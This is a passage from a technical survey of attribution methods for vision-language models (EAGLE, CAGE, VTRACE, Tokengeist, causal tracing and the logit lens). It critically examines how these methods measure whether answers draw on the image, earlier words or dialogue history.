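The sufficiency term is high if the selected regions alone make the words likely, and the necessity term is high if hiding those regions makes the words unlikely. Suppose the cat's face alone gives "cat" a probability of 0.90, and hiding only the face leaves it at 0.85 because the tail is still visible. The face then scores 0.90 for sufficiency and 1 − 0.85 = 0.15 for necessity, for a total of 1.05, whereas necessity alone would have rated it as nearly worthless.

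EAGLE uses a greedy search. It tries every region on its own and keeps the one with the highest score, then tries each remaining region together with the first and keeps the best pair, and so on until it has ranked all n regions. By Chen and colleagues' count, this takes n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = (n² + n)/2 model calls, or 2,080 for 64 regions, and each call has to cover two altered images. Trying every possible selection of 64 regions would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ calls. The greedy search may rank two regions too low if they matter only in combination, because each may look useless at first.

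To separate evidence from prior, EAGLE records the probability of each word as the top-ranked regions appear one after another. If S_r contains the first r regions, the influence score of word t is

$$I_t = \sum_{r=1}^{n}\Bigl[p(y_t \mid S_r, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) - \min_{1 \le j \le n} p(y_t \mid S_j, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\Bigr]$$

A word whose probability stays flat scores near zero, which Chen and colleagues take to mean that it came from the language prior. A high score points to visual evidence. The supplement to their paper gives a different version, which measures how far each probability falls below the highest value instead of how far it rises above the lowest. With four regions and made-up probabilities, the two versions give these scores:

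| Word | 1 region | 2 regions | 3 regions | 4 regions | Above the lowest | Below the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.40 | 0.80 |
| "banana" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 2.40 |
| "tree" | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Both versions identify "tree" as the habitual word, but they disagree about whether "cat" or "banana" depends more on the image.

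Both also start with one region visible, not with a blank image. If the first region raises the probability of "cat" from 0.02 to 0.90 and it then stays there, "cat" scores zero even though the image raised its probability. Including the blank image would fix this. Chen and colleagues test only the ranking of regions, so the influence score, the part of EAGLE that addresses language priors, remains largely untested.

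### How well the ranking works

The table compares EAGLE with earlier methods on COCO captions generated by LLaVA-1.5. The insertion and deletion scores are for whole captions. The next two columns come from the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of the map for an object word falls inside the box or outline that people drew around the object.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Inside the box | Inside the outline | Seconds per explanation |
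|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.530 | 0.532 | 25% | 12% | 15 |
| IGOS++ | 0.529 | 0.517 | 66% | 56% | 36 |
| TAM (single words only) | – | – | 18% | 14% | 2 |
| EAGLE | 0.597 | 0.455 | 81% | 78% | 258 |

LLaVA-CAM's insertion and deletion scores are almost equal, which is about what a random ranking would produce if both tests fill hidden areas in the same way. EAGLE produces a clearly informative ranking, but it takes more than four minutes per caption, and it took more than 13 minutes on InternVL3.5, a newer model. It needs less memory than the two gradient-based methods (16 GB, against 37 GB for LLaVA-CAM and 48 GB for IGOS++) because it only runs the model forwards. Using 36 regions instead of 64 would cut the number of calls to the model by two-thirds, and on Qwen2.5-VL-7B it lowered the insertion score only from 0.701 to 0.687.

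The pointing-game results held on newer models. EAGLE's highest point fell inside the box 78% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 67% for IGOS++, and 81% of the time on InternVL3.5, compared with 58% for IGOS++.

EAGLE's lead was smaller when the models answered questions. With LLaVA-1.5, for example, it scored 0.796 on insertion, against 0.776 for the next-best method. Chen and colleagues attribute this to language priors and reasoning. If most words in an answer don't depend on the picture, their average probability won't change much however the picture's regions are ranked. When they counted only words whose score changed by more than 0.2 with the whole image hidden, EAGLE's lead grew, with a score of 0.687 against 0.608. But that filter compares the full image with no image, a method they had criticised as unreliable.

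### A search that optimises its own test

A more serious objection is that EAGLE searches for almost exactly what the insertion and deletion tests reward. Add up F over every step of the ranking, then divide by the number of regions n and the number of explained words m:

$$\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{r=1}^{n} F(S_r) \approx \text{insertion score} + (1 - \text{deletion score})$$

The search is therefore designed to maximise the combined result of the two tests later used to evaluate it. Most of the methods it is compared with are not, though IGOS++ comes close.

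Searching directly for the best insertion and deletion scores would be the right method if faithfulness simply meant doing well on those tests. But half-hidden images are unusual inputs, and a search through thousands of them may find combinations that score well because the model reacts oddly to the gaps.

Chen and colleagues' own experiments allow a fairer check. They ran EAGLE with each term switched off, using COCO captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

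| Search objective | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency only | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| Necessity only | 0.618 | 0.461 |
| Both | 0.701 | 0.460 |
| Best competing method | 0.561 | 0.507 |

Each term mostly improves the test it resembles, as the objection predicts. However, the search based only on necessity beat the best competitor on insertion by 0.057, even though it didn't optimise for insertion. The search based only on sufficiency lost to IGOS++ on deletion. EAGLE therefore keeps part of its advantage on a test it wasn't built for, but loses much of it.

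The pointing game provides some independent support, since the search never uses the boxes or outlines. It measures plausibility, though, not faithfulness.

In the third test, Chen and colleagues tried to correct models' mistakes on RePOPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. For each wrong answer, they looked for the regions that made the right answer less likely (for example, "No" when the model had said "Yes") and removed them until the model changed its answer. With at most 10% of the regions removed, EAGLE corrected the answer roughly twice as often as the best competing method on all three models tested. In one case, LLaVA-1.5 had reported a snowboard, and EAGLE traced the error to a surfboard. In another, InternVL3.5 had answered "No" about a spoon partly covered by a fork, and changed to "Yes" once the fork's head was removed.

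This test measures the model's answer rather than a probability, so it is further from the search objective. It still rewards finding regions whose removal changes the output, which EAGLE is designed to do. It also requires someone to know the right answer in advance, and it covers only yes-or-no answers, not words in a caption. The surfboard error, like an older model's mistaking a frisbee for a banana, came from misreading the picture, not from a habit of language.

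### When one input goes unused

Researchers call it modality collapse when a model relies on one of its inputs and fails to use another. The usual sign is that a text-only model does about as well on the same task. Sim and colleagues conclude that this often happens in vision-language models, and that the unused input is usually the image. They group the causes under datasets, model behaviour, training signals and tasks.

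Datasets contain patterns that let models answer without using the image. In one study of counting, models answered "two" 51% of the time. Some models also give text more attention than images. Training can encourage this by matching whole images to whole captions without linking words to regions of the image. X-VLM, which was trained on region descriptions and about 4 million images, outperformed BLIP, which was trained on 129 million images with only whole captions. Some tasks barely need an image. People who classified Japanese Wikipedia pages by topic often found the images distracting or misleading.

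These causes interact, and the survey gives no way to measure how much each contributes. Parcalabescu and Frank also leave open whether the high text shares in their four models come from training and architecture or from test questions with too many clues in their wording.

Sim and colleagues also criticise measures that hide or swap inputs, including MM-SHAP. Suppose photographs of dogs usually show grass. If a researcher removes the word "dog" from the text, the model may still get the answer from the grass, and the test will underestimate how much the model normally uses the word. This is a strong objection to removing one input at a time. It is weaker against Shapley values, which would split the credit between the word and the grass, though an equal split doesn't show which of the two the model used when both were available.

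### What right and wrong answers can't show

Most of these measurements used models from 2023 to 2025, and newer models make far fewer visual mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The best five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers across the 18 models, and more time to reason helped much less on visual questions than on text.

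*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual intuition, found a different mix of errors. Among 8,573 failures from 24 models, 53% were errors of perception and 41% were failures to infer something the picture didn't directly show, such as an object hidden behind another. Only 5% were errors of logic. The two tests use different tasks and categories, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting prompts that at least one of five models had failed, so their 73% describes errors on deliberately difficult prompts rather than in typical use.

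Neither figure measures reliance on language. If a model reports three steamless mugs where there are four, it may have used the image and missed one, or it may have written a number that often appears in such answers. Both count as perception errors, but better image encoding could help with a missed mug and might do nothing about a language habit.

Correct answers are just as ambiguous. In the study by Asadi and colleagues, models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. This doesn't mean that they ignored the image in 70–80% of cases when they had one, because a model that could guess an answer without the image may still read it from the image. The figure also includes lucky guesses. On a test with four options, a model that scores 80% with images would keep 31% of its accuracy by choosing at random.

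Guesses made without the image can be very good, however. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed every frontier model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones, so a convincing description of an X-ray doesn't prove that the model used the image.

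In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue that a model answering without an image may rely on clues in the question, or may internally represent a false image and answer from that. They looked for traces of this behaviour in models that did have the image. They labelled a response as suspect if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as sound if the model without the image said it couldn't answer. They then trained probes on the model's internal vectors to distinguish suspect responses from sound ones.

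A simple probe given one response at a time was right 72% of the time on a small model, Ovis2.5-2B, and 61% of the time on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model; chance is 50%. When given a pair with one response of each kind, the best probes reached 92% and 77%. So the vectors contain some information about which answers the model could also produce without the image. But if a model reads an X-ray correctly and could also have guessed the result, its answer is still labelled "suspect". Ben-Levi and colleagues call their label a proxy and leave later work to test whether the two mechanisms cause the answers.

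A picture that contradicts the language habit is more informative than one that fits it. If a model generates "yellow" for a green banana, the word probably came from habit. If it generates "green", the picture can override the habit. We can't infer from either result how much the picture and the habit each contributed when the same model generated "yellow" for a yellow banana.

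## Influence that passes through earlier words and earlier dialogue turns

In the cat caption, "banana" makes "tree" likely even without the picture. But the model wrote "banana" because the photograph shows banana leaves, so the leaves influenced "tree" through "banana". Someone who looked only at direct influence would wrongly conclude that the model had predicted "tree" from the text alone.

The problem grows with the length of the text. A model that reasons step by step may describe the relevant detail in its first sentence and rely on that description from then on. In a conversation, the description may be several turns back, and another speaker may have responded to it since.

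One remedy is to multiply the weights along each path and add up the paths. Suppose an attribution method gives the leaves a direct weight of 0.1 for "tree" and 0.5 for "banana", and gives "banana" a weight of 0.6 for "tree". The total for the leaves is then

$$0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.4$$

which is four times their direct weight.

### CAGE and its attribution graph

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* applies this remedy to text-only models with a method called CAGE. Its attribution graph has a node for every prompt and output token, and each edge is weighted by one token's direct influence on a later one. These weights can come from any attribution method that can explain a single token. (Graphs of a model's internal features are also called attribution graphs, but they are different.)

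The graph has two defining properties. Causality means that edges run only from earlier tokens to later generated ones. Row stochasticity means that the weights leading into each generated token are never negative and add up to one. CAGE enforces row stochasticity by setting negative weights to zero and dividing the rest by their sum.

The example fits these rules if the prompt supplies the remaining weight:

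| Direct influence on | Leaves | Prompt | "banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "banana" | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| "tree" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The leaves get 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the credit for "tree", and the prompt gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. These shares add up to one because "banana" passes all its credit back to the inputs.

For longer texts, let A be the matrix of direct weights, with one row for each token. Multiplying A by itself gives the total weight of all paths with two edges, multiplying again gives those with three, and so on. The sum over all paths is

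$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends because edges only run forwards, so no path can loop. Each row of Y then explains one word.

A drawback of making the weights add up to one is that CAGE gives earlier tokens the same total credit for every word, however little that word depended on them. If no earlier token mattered much, CAGE scales up the weak weights until they sum to one.

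The paper compares CAGE with adding up direct scores, using five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. CAGE did better in every deletion test, by 11–16% on average. The 40% average gain that the paper highlights comes from a different test, which uses maths problems padded with irrelevant sentences. That test measures how many of the necessary sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. Explanations score well if they match what a person would need to solve the problem, so the test is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

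CAGE also discards evidence against a word. This seems hard to avoid, because multiplying negative weights along a path makes the sign flip from step to step. In the paper's experiments with negative weights and no scaling, some values grew out of control. In one comparison, the deletion score worsened from 0.186 to 0.214.

### VTRACE, which follows every path back to the picture

VTRACE, which Yuan and colleagues released in September 2026, extends the idea to models that take images. It starts from a matrix of direct weights between all pairs of tokens. In each layer of the language model, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to a token j, and together these contributions form an update to j's vector. The weight from token i to token j measures how much i contributed in the direction of that update:

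$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\Bigl[\sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{(\ell,h)}\,\bigl\langle \tilde f_i^{(\ell,h)},\, \Delta_j^{(\ell)}\bigr\rangle\Bigr]_+}{\bigl\lVert \Delta_j^{(\ell)}\bigr\rVert}$$

Here L is the number of layers, α is the attention weight that head h gives to token i, and Δ is the whole update. The vector f̃ is what the head would copy from i, minus the average for input tokens of the same kind (image or prompt text). Subtracting the average removes what all image patches have in common. The square brackets with the plus sign replace negative values with zero.

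VTRACE then divides all the weights by the largest one and sums over all paths:

$$R = \hat W + \hat W^2 + \hat W^3 + \dots = (I-\hat W)^{-1} - I$$

This is CAGE's formula written differently and with different scaling, so the weights leading into a token can now add up to more than one.

VTRACE scores an input token by multiplying the token's total weight on the explained words by one plus the total weight that reaches the token from earlier tokens. A prompt word therefore gets credit for image information that passes through it. The same influence can count twice, once for the image patch and once for the prompt word.

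The last step makes image and text scores comparable. Yuan and colleagues hold the response fixed and measure how far its log probability falls when they blank out the image, the prompt text or both. If these drops are D_I, D_T and D_both, the Shapley values of the two "players" are

$$\phi_I = \tfrac12\,(D_I + D_{\text{both}} - D_T), \qquad \phi_T = \tfrac12\,(D_T + D_{\text{both}} - D_I)$$

Suppose the drops are 3 for the image, 2 for the text and 4 for both. The Shapley values are then 2.5 for the image and 1.5 for the text, so the image's share is 62.5%. If the path scores add up to 10 for the image and 40 for the text, VTRACE multiplies every image score by 6.67, which brings the image total to 66.7 and its share to 62.5%. The ranking of patches within the image stays the same. If either Shapley value is zero or negative, VTRACE skips this step.

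In one example, the relevant part of the picture was an officer's cap, which ranked 164th out of 176 image patches by direct weights. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and summing all the paths raised it to 2nd. Much of its influence had passed through words in the model's reasoning such as "wearing" and "badge".

Two other recent methods also follow influence through generated words. As Yuan and colleagues describe them, FlashTrace works backwards in a limited number of steps, finding the most important reasoning tokens at each step and explaining those next, while FlowTracer treats attention as a network of pipes with limited capacity, in which whatever flows into a token must flow out again. The table averages Yuan and colleagues' results on six visual reasoning benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the responses, and each method ranked image and prompt tokens together. IFR,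 which measures direct contributions, is included for comparison.

| Method | Influence it follows | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | Direct only | 0.536 | 0.249 |
| FlowTracer | Flow through the attention network | 0.526 | 0.253 |
| FlashTrace | A few steps back | 0.573 | 0.224 |
| VTRACE | All paths | 0.614 | 0.182 |

VTRACE's insertion scores were on average 7.1% higher than those of the best competing method on each benchmark, and its deletion scores were 18.0% lower. When the methods ranked only image tokens, the gains were 6.8% for insertion and 9.3% for deletion. The lead was less consistent on InternVL3.5-8B, where attention rollout, a much older method, narrowly beat VTRACE on insertion for one benchmark.

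Most of the improvement comes from the indirect paths. Without them, VTRACE's insertion score fell from 0.610 to 0.470, below IFR's. Leaving out the rescaling of image against text lowered the score only to 0.602. Adding indirect paths to IFR improved that method too, so the benefit doesn't depend on VTRACE's weights.

Yuan and colleagues also measured the share of credit for an answer that reached the image, before any rescaling. It was 0.7% with direct weights, 6.2% with paths of up to eight edges and 8.5% with all paths. Some of this increase would occur even with random weights, because every path leads backwards and the image is usually near the start of the sequence. Longer paths still improved both insertion and deletion when patches were ranked only against one another, which is better evidence that longer paths help.

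VTRACE is also fast. It explained all the words of a response in about a quarter of a second, while EAGLE needed more than four minutes for a caption on a different model. But VTRACE depends on what the model writes down, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that it can miss important regions that the written reasoning doesn't clearly reflect. In a picture of a player at a table with balls on it, VTRACE found the balls but also highlighted the player and the edge of the table.

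### Do multiplied weights measure causal influence?

In simple cases they can. Suppose the model writes "banana" with a probability of 0.8 when the leaves are visible and 0.2 when they are hidden. Suppose also that "tree" has a probability of 0.7 after "banana" and 0.1 after any other word, whatever the picture shows. If the model writes freely, the probability that "tree" comes next is

$$\text{leaves visible: } 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

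$$\text{leaves hidden: } 0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.22$$

The leaves raise the probability by 0.36, which is the product of the two separate effects, (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.7 − 0.1). If the response were held fixed, the measured effect would be zero, because "banana" would stay in place when the leaves were removed.

The multiplication works here because both weights are changes in probability and all that matters about the earlier word is whether it is "banana". CAGE's weights are instead shares of credit, and VTRACE's measure how much information attention moves between tokens. Words also carry several kinds of information at once. Suppose a second dog in a picture makes the model write "dogs" instead of "dog", but both words make "barking" equally likely later on. The second dog then has no influence on "barking". But the weight from the second dog to "dogs" and the weight from "dogs"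 to "barking" may both be large, so multiplying them wrongly credits the second dog.

The result also depends on how a method scales its weights. In the example of the leaves, dividing by the largest weight, as VTRACE does, turns 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 into 0.17, 0.83 and 1. The total for the leaves becomes 0.17 + 0.83 × 1 = 1.0, six times their direct weight instead of four. The ratio changes because doubling every weight, for example, doubles the direct influence but quadruples the influence through two-edge paths. Nothing in the model determines which scale is right. VTRACE has a setting that discounts longer paths, and Yuan and colleagues got the best results with no discount. For IFR, the best setting halved a path's weight with each additional edge.

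The CAGE paper describes the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence rather than a direct account of the model's computation, and states that it assumes influence combines linearly.

The deletion and insertion tests only partly settle the matter. Yuan and colleagues kept the whole response fixed, so hiding the leaves couldn't replace "banana" with another word, but it could still change the vectors at that position, which the model uses to predict later words. The tests cover indirect influence through those vectors but not through a change of word. They also score the response as a whole, so a region that affected "banana" but not "tree" would still count as important. They are therefore good evidence that VTRACE ranks the inputs to a whole response well, but weaker evidence for a particular chain, such as the one from the cap through "badge" to the answer.

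### Dialogue about an image

In a conversation, some of the earlier text comes from another speaker. *Visual Dialog* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2016) includes an example about a photograph of two people in wheelchairs. Someone asks how many people are on wheelchairs ("Two"), then "What are their genders?" ("One male and one female"), and then "Which one is holding a racket?" ("The woman"). The last answer depends on both the picture and the earlier turns, which establish who "which one" refers to.

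The VisDial dataset contains ten questions and answers for each of about 123,000 images. Pairs of crowd workers wrote them in a live chat. One worker saw only a caption and asked questions to imagine the scene better, and the other saw the image and answered. Pronouns occur in 38% of the questions and in 98% of the dialogues, which suggests that a model needs the dialogue history to do well.

The task is to answer freely, but in the standard evaluation the system ranks 100 candidate answers to each question, given the image, the caption and the earlier turns. The candidates include the answer the person gave, answers to 50 similar questions and the 30 most popular answers in the dataset, and random answers fill the remaining places. A generative model ranks the candidates by the probability it assigns to each. Das and colleagues chose this format because automatic scores for free text agree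 poorly with people's judgements of dialogue. The earlier answers are always the human ones, so a model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

They trained simple models with and without each input. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the human answer's position in the model's ranking.

| Inputs | Generative model | Model trained to choose |
|---|---|---|
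| Question only | 0.505 | 0.551 |
| Question and history | 0.506 | 0.558 |
| Question and image | 0.520 | 0.576 |
| Question, image and history | 0.520 | 0.581 |

The image helped a little, and the history barely helped the generative model. More elaborate ways of encoding the history did better, but the best generative model reached only 0.526.

### Dialogue without the image or the history

Massiceti, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue*, used canonical correlation analysis, a classical statistical method, to learn which answers go with which questions, ignoring both the image and the history. The resulting model took two seconds to train and had about 180,000 parameters, against 17 million or more for the neural networks. Its average ranking of the human answer was comparable to theirs. Massiceti and colleagues also asked two dialogue models about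 things that weren't in the picture. Shown a man and a woman sitting in front of a mural and asked "How many cows are there?", the models gave answers such as "Three".

*Response to "Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue" (Massiceti et al., 2018)* (2019) objected that the simple method did well on average rank but fell behind on every other measure. It also noted that Das and colleagues had already reported small gaps between models with and without the extra inputs. Both points are fair, but the second strengthens the case that VisDial scores are weak evidence of whether a model uses the picture.

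Massiceti and colleagues also showed that the ranking can penalise good answers. In one example, the person had answered "No" to the question "Does she have long hair?" The simple method ranked "No, it is short hair" first and "No" 41st, so it scored badly even though its top answer meant the same thing.

Later versions of VisDial addressed this by having people rate how well each candidate answers the question. *History for Visual Dialog* (Agarwal, Bui and colleagues, 2020) compared two scores: NDCG, which uses those ratings to give credit for every acceptable answer ranked near the top, and mean reciprocal rank, which counts only the answer the person gave in the original dialogue. Both are on a scale of 0 to 100 here.

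| Inputs besides the question | NDCG | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| History | 51.7 | 59.7 |
| Image | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Image and history | 60.3 | 64.3 |

The dialogue history and the image are equally useful when measured by mean reciprocal rank, but the image matters much more when measured by NDCG, and adding the history to it then helps almost not at all. This is probably because the history helps a model predict how a particular person would phrase an answer more than it helps the model find a correct one. The history still had some use on NDCG, since the best way of combining the inputs raised the score to 62.4.

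Agarwal and colleagues then showed crowd workers an image and a question without the history, and asked whether they could answer it. They kept cases where at least two of three workers agreed, and concluded that only a small part of the dataset needs the history. The questions that do need it come from 97 dialogues, which they released as a harder test set called VisDialConv. *Modality-Balanced Models for Visual Dialogue* (2020) reports a similar result from a manual check, in which the image alone was enough to answer more than three-quarters of the questions. A pronoun in a question doesn't reliably show that the question needs the history. If only one man is in the picture, people can answer "Is he wearing a hat?" without the earlier turns.

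Researchers also disagree about how the history should influence an answer. *Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog* (2019) argues that a model shouldn't feed the history directly into the part that produces the answer. The model could instead use the history only to interpret the question, for example to work out whom "he" refers to. Agarwal and colleagues built a model along these lines. It did about as well as one that used the history directly (NDCG scores of 60.2 and 60.3), so their results don't favour either design.

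### What two cooperating models tell each other

A more direct way to measure influence across turns is to corrupt one part of a conversation and see how the outcome changes. Mironenco, Kianfar and colleagues (2017) did this in *Examining Cooperation in Visual Dialog Models*, using two models that play a guessing game. Both receive a caption, but only the answering model receives the image. The questioning model asks ten questions and tries to pick out the right image from about 40,000. A score of 93 means it ranked the right image above 93% of the others, and chance is 50. In each condition, the researchers replaced one kind of information with random content.

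| Information replaced | Score after 1 round | Score after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| Image | 93.1 | 92.2 |
| Answers | 93.0 | 91.7 |
| Questions | 92.5 | 89.6 |
| Caption | 50.0 | 52.5 |

The score depended almost entirely on the caption. Even with nothing replaced, it was slightly lower after ten rounds of conversation than after one. Swapping "yes" and "no" in the answers changed it by less than 0.3 points.

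In one example, replacing the image with noise changed the answer to "is he wearing a hat?" from "yes" to "no", but didn't noticeably affect the questioning model's ranking of the images. Someone who studied only the answering model would have seen that the image influenced the answer, but missed that the answer had almost no influence on the guess. However, the experiment used a single system from 2017, and Mironenco and colleagues didn't test the version trained by reinforcement learning to play the game well.

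### Whether models keep track of what both speakers know

When someone says on the phone that there is a dog outside, both speakers can treat that as known from then on. In *Can Visual Dialogue Models Do Scorekeeping?*, Madureira and Schlangen (2022) tested whether dialogue models represent this change. They used rules to turn VisDial questions and answers into statements, such as "it is sunny", and their opposites. A statement is private while only the person who sees the image knows whether it is true, and becomes shared once that person gives the relevant answer.

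A small classifier learned to give each statement one of four labels, combining true or false with private or shared. Its inputs were a vector for the statement and an answering model's internal vector for the dialogue so far. For three versions of the answering model, the classifier was right 61–62% of the time at the fifth turn. When it was trained with random or blank vectors in place of the dialogue vectors, it was right only 35–38% of the time, so the dialogue vectors contained relevant information. On a separate sample of 94 cases, people were right 92% of the time and the classifier 50–52%.

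The labels were also inconsistent from turn to turn. Each statement should change from private to shared exactly once, at the turn that reveals it, but only 38% did. The "true" or "false" label should never change, but only 45% of statements kept the same one throughout. The classifier distinguished true from false more easily once a statement was shared, which suggests that the vectors held more information from the conversation than from the image.

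As with any probe, these results don't show whether the model used the information when it answered. The rules also produced some ungrammatical statements, and some facts tend to come up early or late in a dialogue, which gives the classifier a clue unrelated to the model. All three versions date from 2017–2019. Madureira and Schlangen point out that VisDial does little to make models learn this skill.

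### Explaining a generated turn

Few methods explain the turns that a model generates in a dialogue about an image. In an early attempt, *Are You Talking to Me?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2017) built a generative model for VisDial and treated its attention weights over image regions and earlier turns as the "reason" for each answer. They trained it against a second network, which received the answer and the attended parts of the image and history, and judged whether a person had written the answer. This training rewards answers that sound human and fit those parts, but it doesn't test whether the highlighted regions or turns caused the answer. Among newer methods, Token Activation Map has only unscored examples from conversations, and Yuan and colleagues say they have yet to test VTRACE on longer interactions.

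The most developed recent work on conversations covers only text. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces a claim back through the turns of a conversation in which the model can also call software tools. In one example, an airline's assistant told a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". *Tokengeist* traced the claim to an earlier turn in which the assistant had judged the customer eligible. That judgement relied on the customer's health reason and on an insurance record the assistant had found using the customer's ID. An ordinary attribution method gave the highest score to the message just before the claim, which confirmed the cancellation but did not mention insurance. In this failure, which Tang and colleagues call provenance collapse, the original source gets a low score because the model has already restated its content in a later turn.

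Their method, Tokengeist, works backwards:

1. Use any attribution method to score the earlier turns for the claim, and keep the top three.
2. If a turn comes from the user or the system prompt, stop there.
3. If it is the result of a tool, move to the assistant's turn that called the tool.
4. If it comes from the assistant, explain that whole turn in the same way, going back at most eight steps.
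5. At each turn in the resulting graph, drop links with less than 85% of the strongest link's score.

The evaluation of Tokengeist covered 3,970 claims from 685 conversations. Across four open models, ordinary attribution found 11–38% of the original sources, while Tokengeist found 82–94%. Tokengeist also did better on a measure that penalises wrong links, which matters because a method can find more sources just by returning more turns.

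These figures measure how well Tokengeist finds the turns that contain the necessary information, which aren't always the turns the model relied on. Language models wrote the reference answers, and people checked only some of them. In the larger part of the test, the conversations came from GPT-4.1, but Tokengeist took its scores from other models that processed the transcripts afterwards. Tang and colleagues present this as an advantage because it lets them trace conversations with closed models, but it also means that the scores don't come from the computation that produced the text. Because Tokengeist explains each earlier assistant turn as a whole, it can also trace the sources of sentences unrelated to the claim.

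Adding images would create another difficulty. Suppose a model describes a dog that isn't in the picture, the user asks "What colour is the dog?", and the model answers "Brown". Tokengeist stops at user turns, so along that path it would treat the question as an original source. But the user asked about a dog only because the model had mentioned one. To find the original error, a method would have to trace the answer back through the user's question to the model's earlier description, and from there to the picture.

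## Tracing the computation inside the model

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a word, but not the computation in between. Suppose a model reports five fingers on a hand that has six. A good map for "five" would highlight the hand whether the model had miscounted the fingers or had recognised a hand and produced the usual number. To tell these errors apart, a researcher must find out which visual tokens hold information about the fingers, which layers use it and what they compute from it. Token-level graphs such as CAGE and VTRACE show which tokens the influence passed through, but not what the model did with the information at each one.

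### Restoring one vector at a time

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted a method called causal tracing from text-only models to BLIP, an older vision-language model. BLIP has an image encoder, a question encoder that combines the question with the image, and a decoder that writes the answer. For a picture of a brown cow and a question about its colour, the method takes three steps:

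1. Run the model normally and record the vector of every token at every layer.
2. Add noise to all 577 vectors that represent the image and run the model again, so that the probability of "brown" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one recorded vector, for one token at one layer.

The result is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\Gamma = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

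If "brown" has a probability of 0.80 normally, 0.10 with noise and 0.31 after the repair, Γ is 0.21 / 0.70 = 0.30.

Palit and colleagues ran this on 200 questions about colour, which BLIP usually answers correctly. Restoring a vector made a clear difference only in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and in the last three layers of the decoder. They suggest that the image may play no part until the last layers, or that the last layers may override whatever earlier ones contributed.

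The experiment can't separate the two, because BLIP's question encoder takes in the image again at every layer. A vector restored at an early layer then passes through many more layers that still receive the noisy image, so an early layer could matter a lot and still show almost no recovery. Palit and colleagues suggest restoring several vectors at once, which would be a better test. The experiment also uses single-word answers, so the results don't show how BLIP writes a caption.

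### Where LLaVA keeps an object

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, asked which of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens hold information about an object. The information could stay in the tokens at the object's position, or the model might rely on "register" tokens, a few background tokens with unusually large values that seem to summarise the whole image.

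They replaced selected tokens with an average visual token and checked whether the model still identified the object. The model had to describe the image, answer "Is there a [object] in this image?", or answer a specific question such as "What is on the bed?". The table shows the percentage of correct identifications that the model lost.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Descriptions | Yes/no questions | Specific questions |
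|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 13 | 33 | 15 | 33 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33 | 72 | 51 | 87 |
| Highest-ranked by a gradient method | 40 | 49 | 36 | 50 |
| Register tokens | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Random | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the information was therefore near the object, but not strictly inside its outline. Including the adjacent tokens more than doubled the losses, as we would expect if the image encoder mixes information between neighbouring patches. The tokens selected by the gradient method were less useful than those selected by the object's position.

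The percentages for descriptions and yes/no questions are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, so they appear to come from about 40 images, although the filtered dataset has 4,318. Results from a second model, LLaVA-Phi, support the main result and appear to come from several hundred images. Replacing the object and adjacent tokens made it fail on 83% of descriptions and 86% of yes/no answers. The larger effect on descriptions in LLaVA-1.5 may therefore be specific to that model or sample.

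The choice of images also favours a local result. Neo and colleagues kept only small objects that the model named in the original picture but failed to name once noise covered them. This filter sensibly excludes objects the model could guess from context, but it also excludes predictable words like "tree" in "banana tree".

### When visual tokens become readable

A visual token enters the language model as a vector that doesn't correspond to any word. Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens at each layer to see whether this changes. In 170 images with large objects, an average of 23.7% of the tokens on the object decoded to its name in the best layer for each image, typically around layer 26 of 33. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was only 6.5%, again in the later layers.

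These figures probably understate how much is readable, because many tokens decoded to something more specific. Tokens on one sweater decoded to "diam" and "cross", apparently for its diamond pattern. But the model doesn't always use the information that can be read from its tokens. In a picture of apples, numbers that might have been counts appeared in background tokens. Replacing those tokens didn't change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared in the logit lens afterwards.

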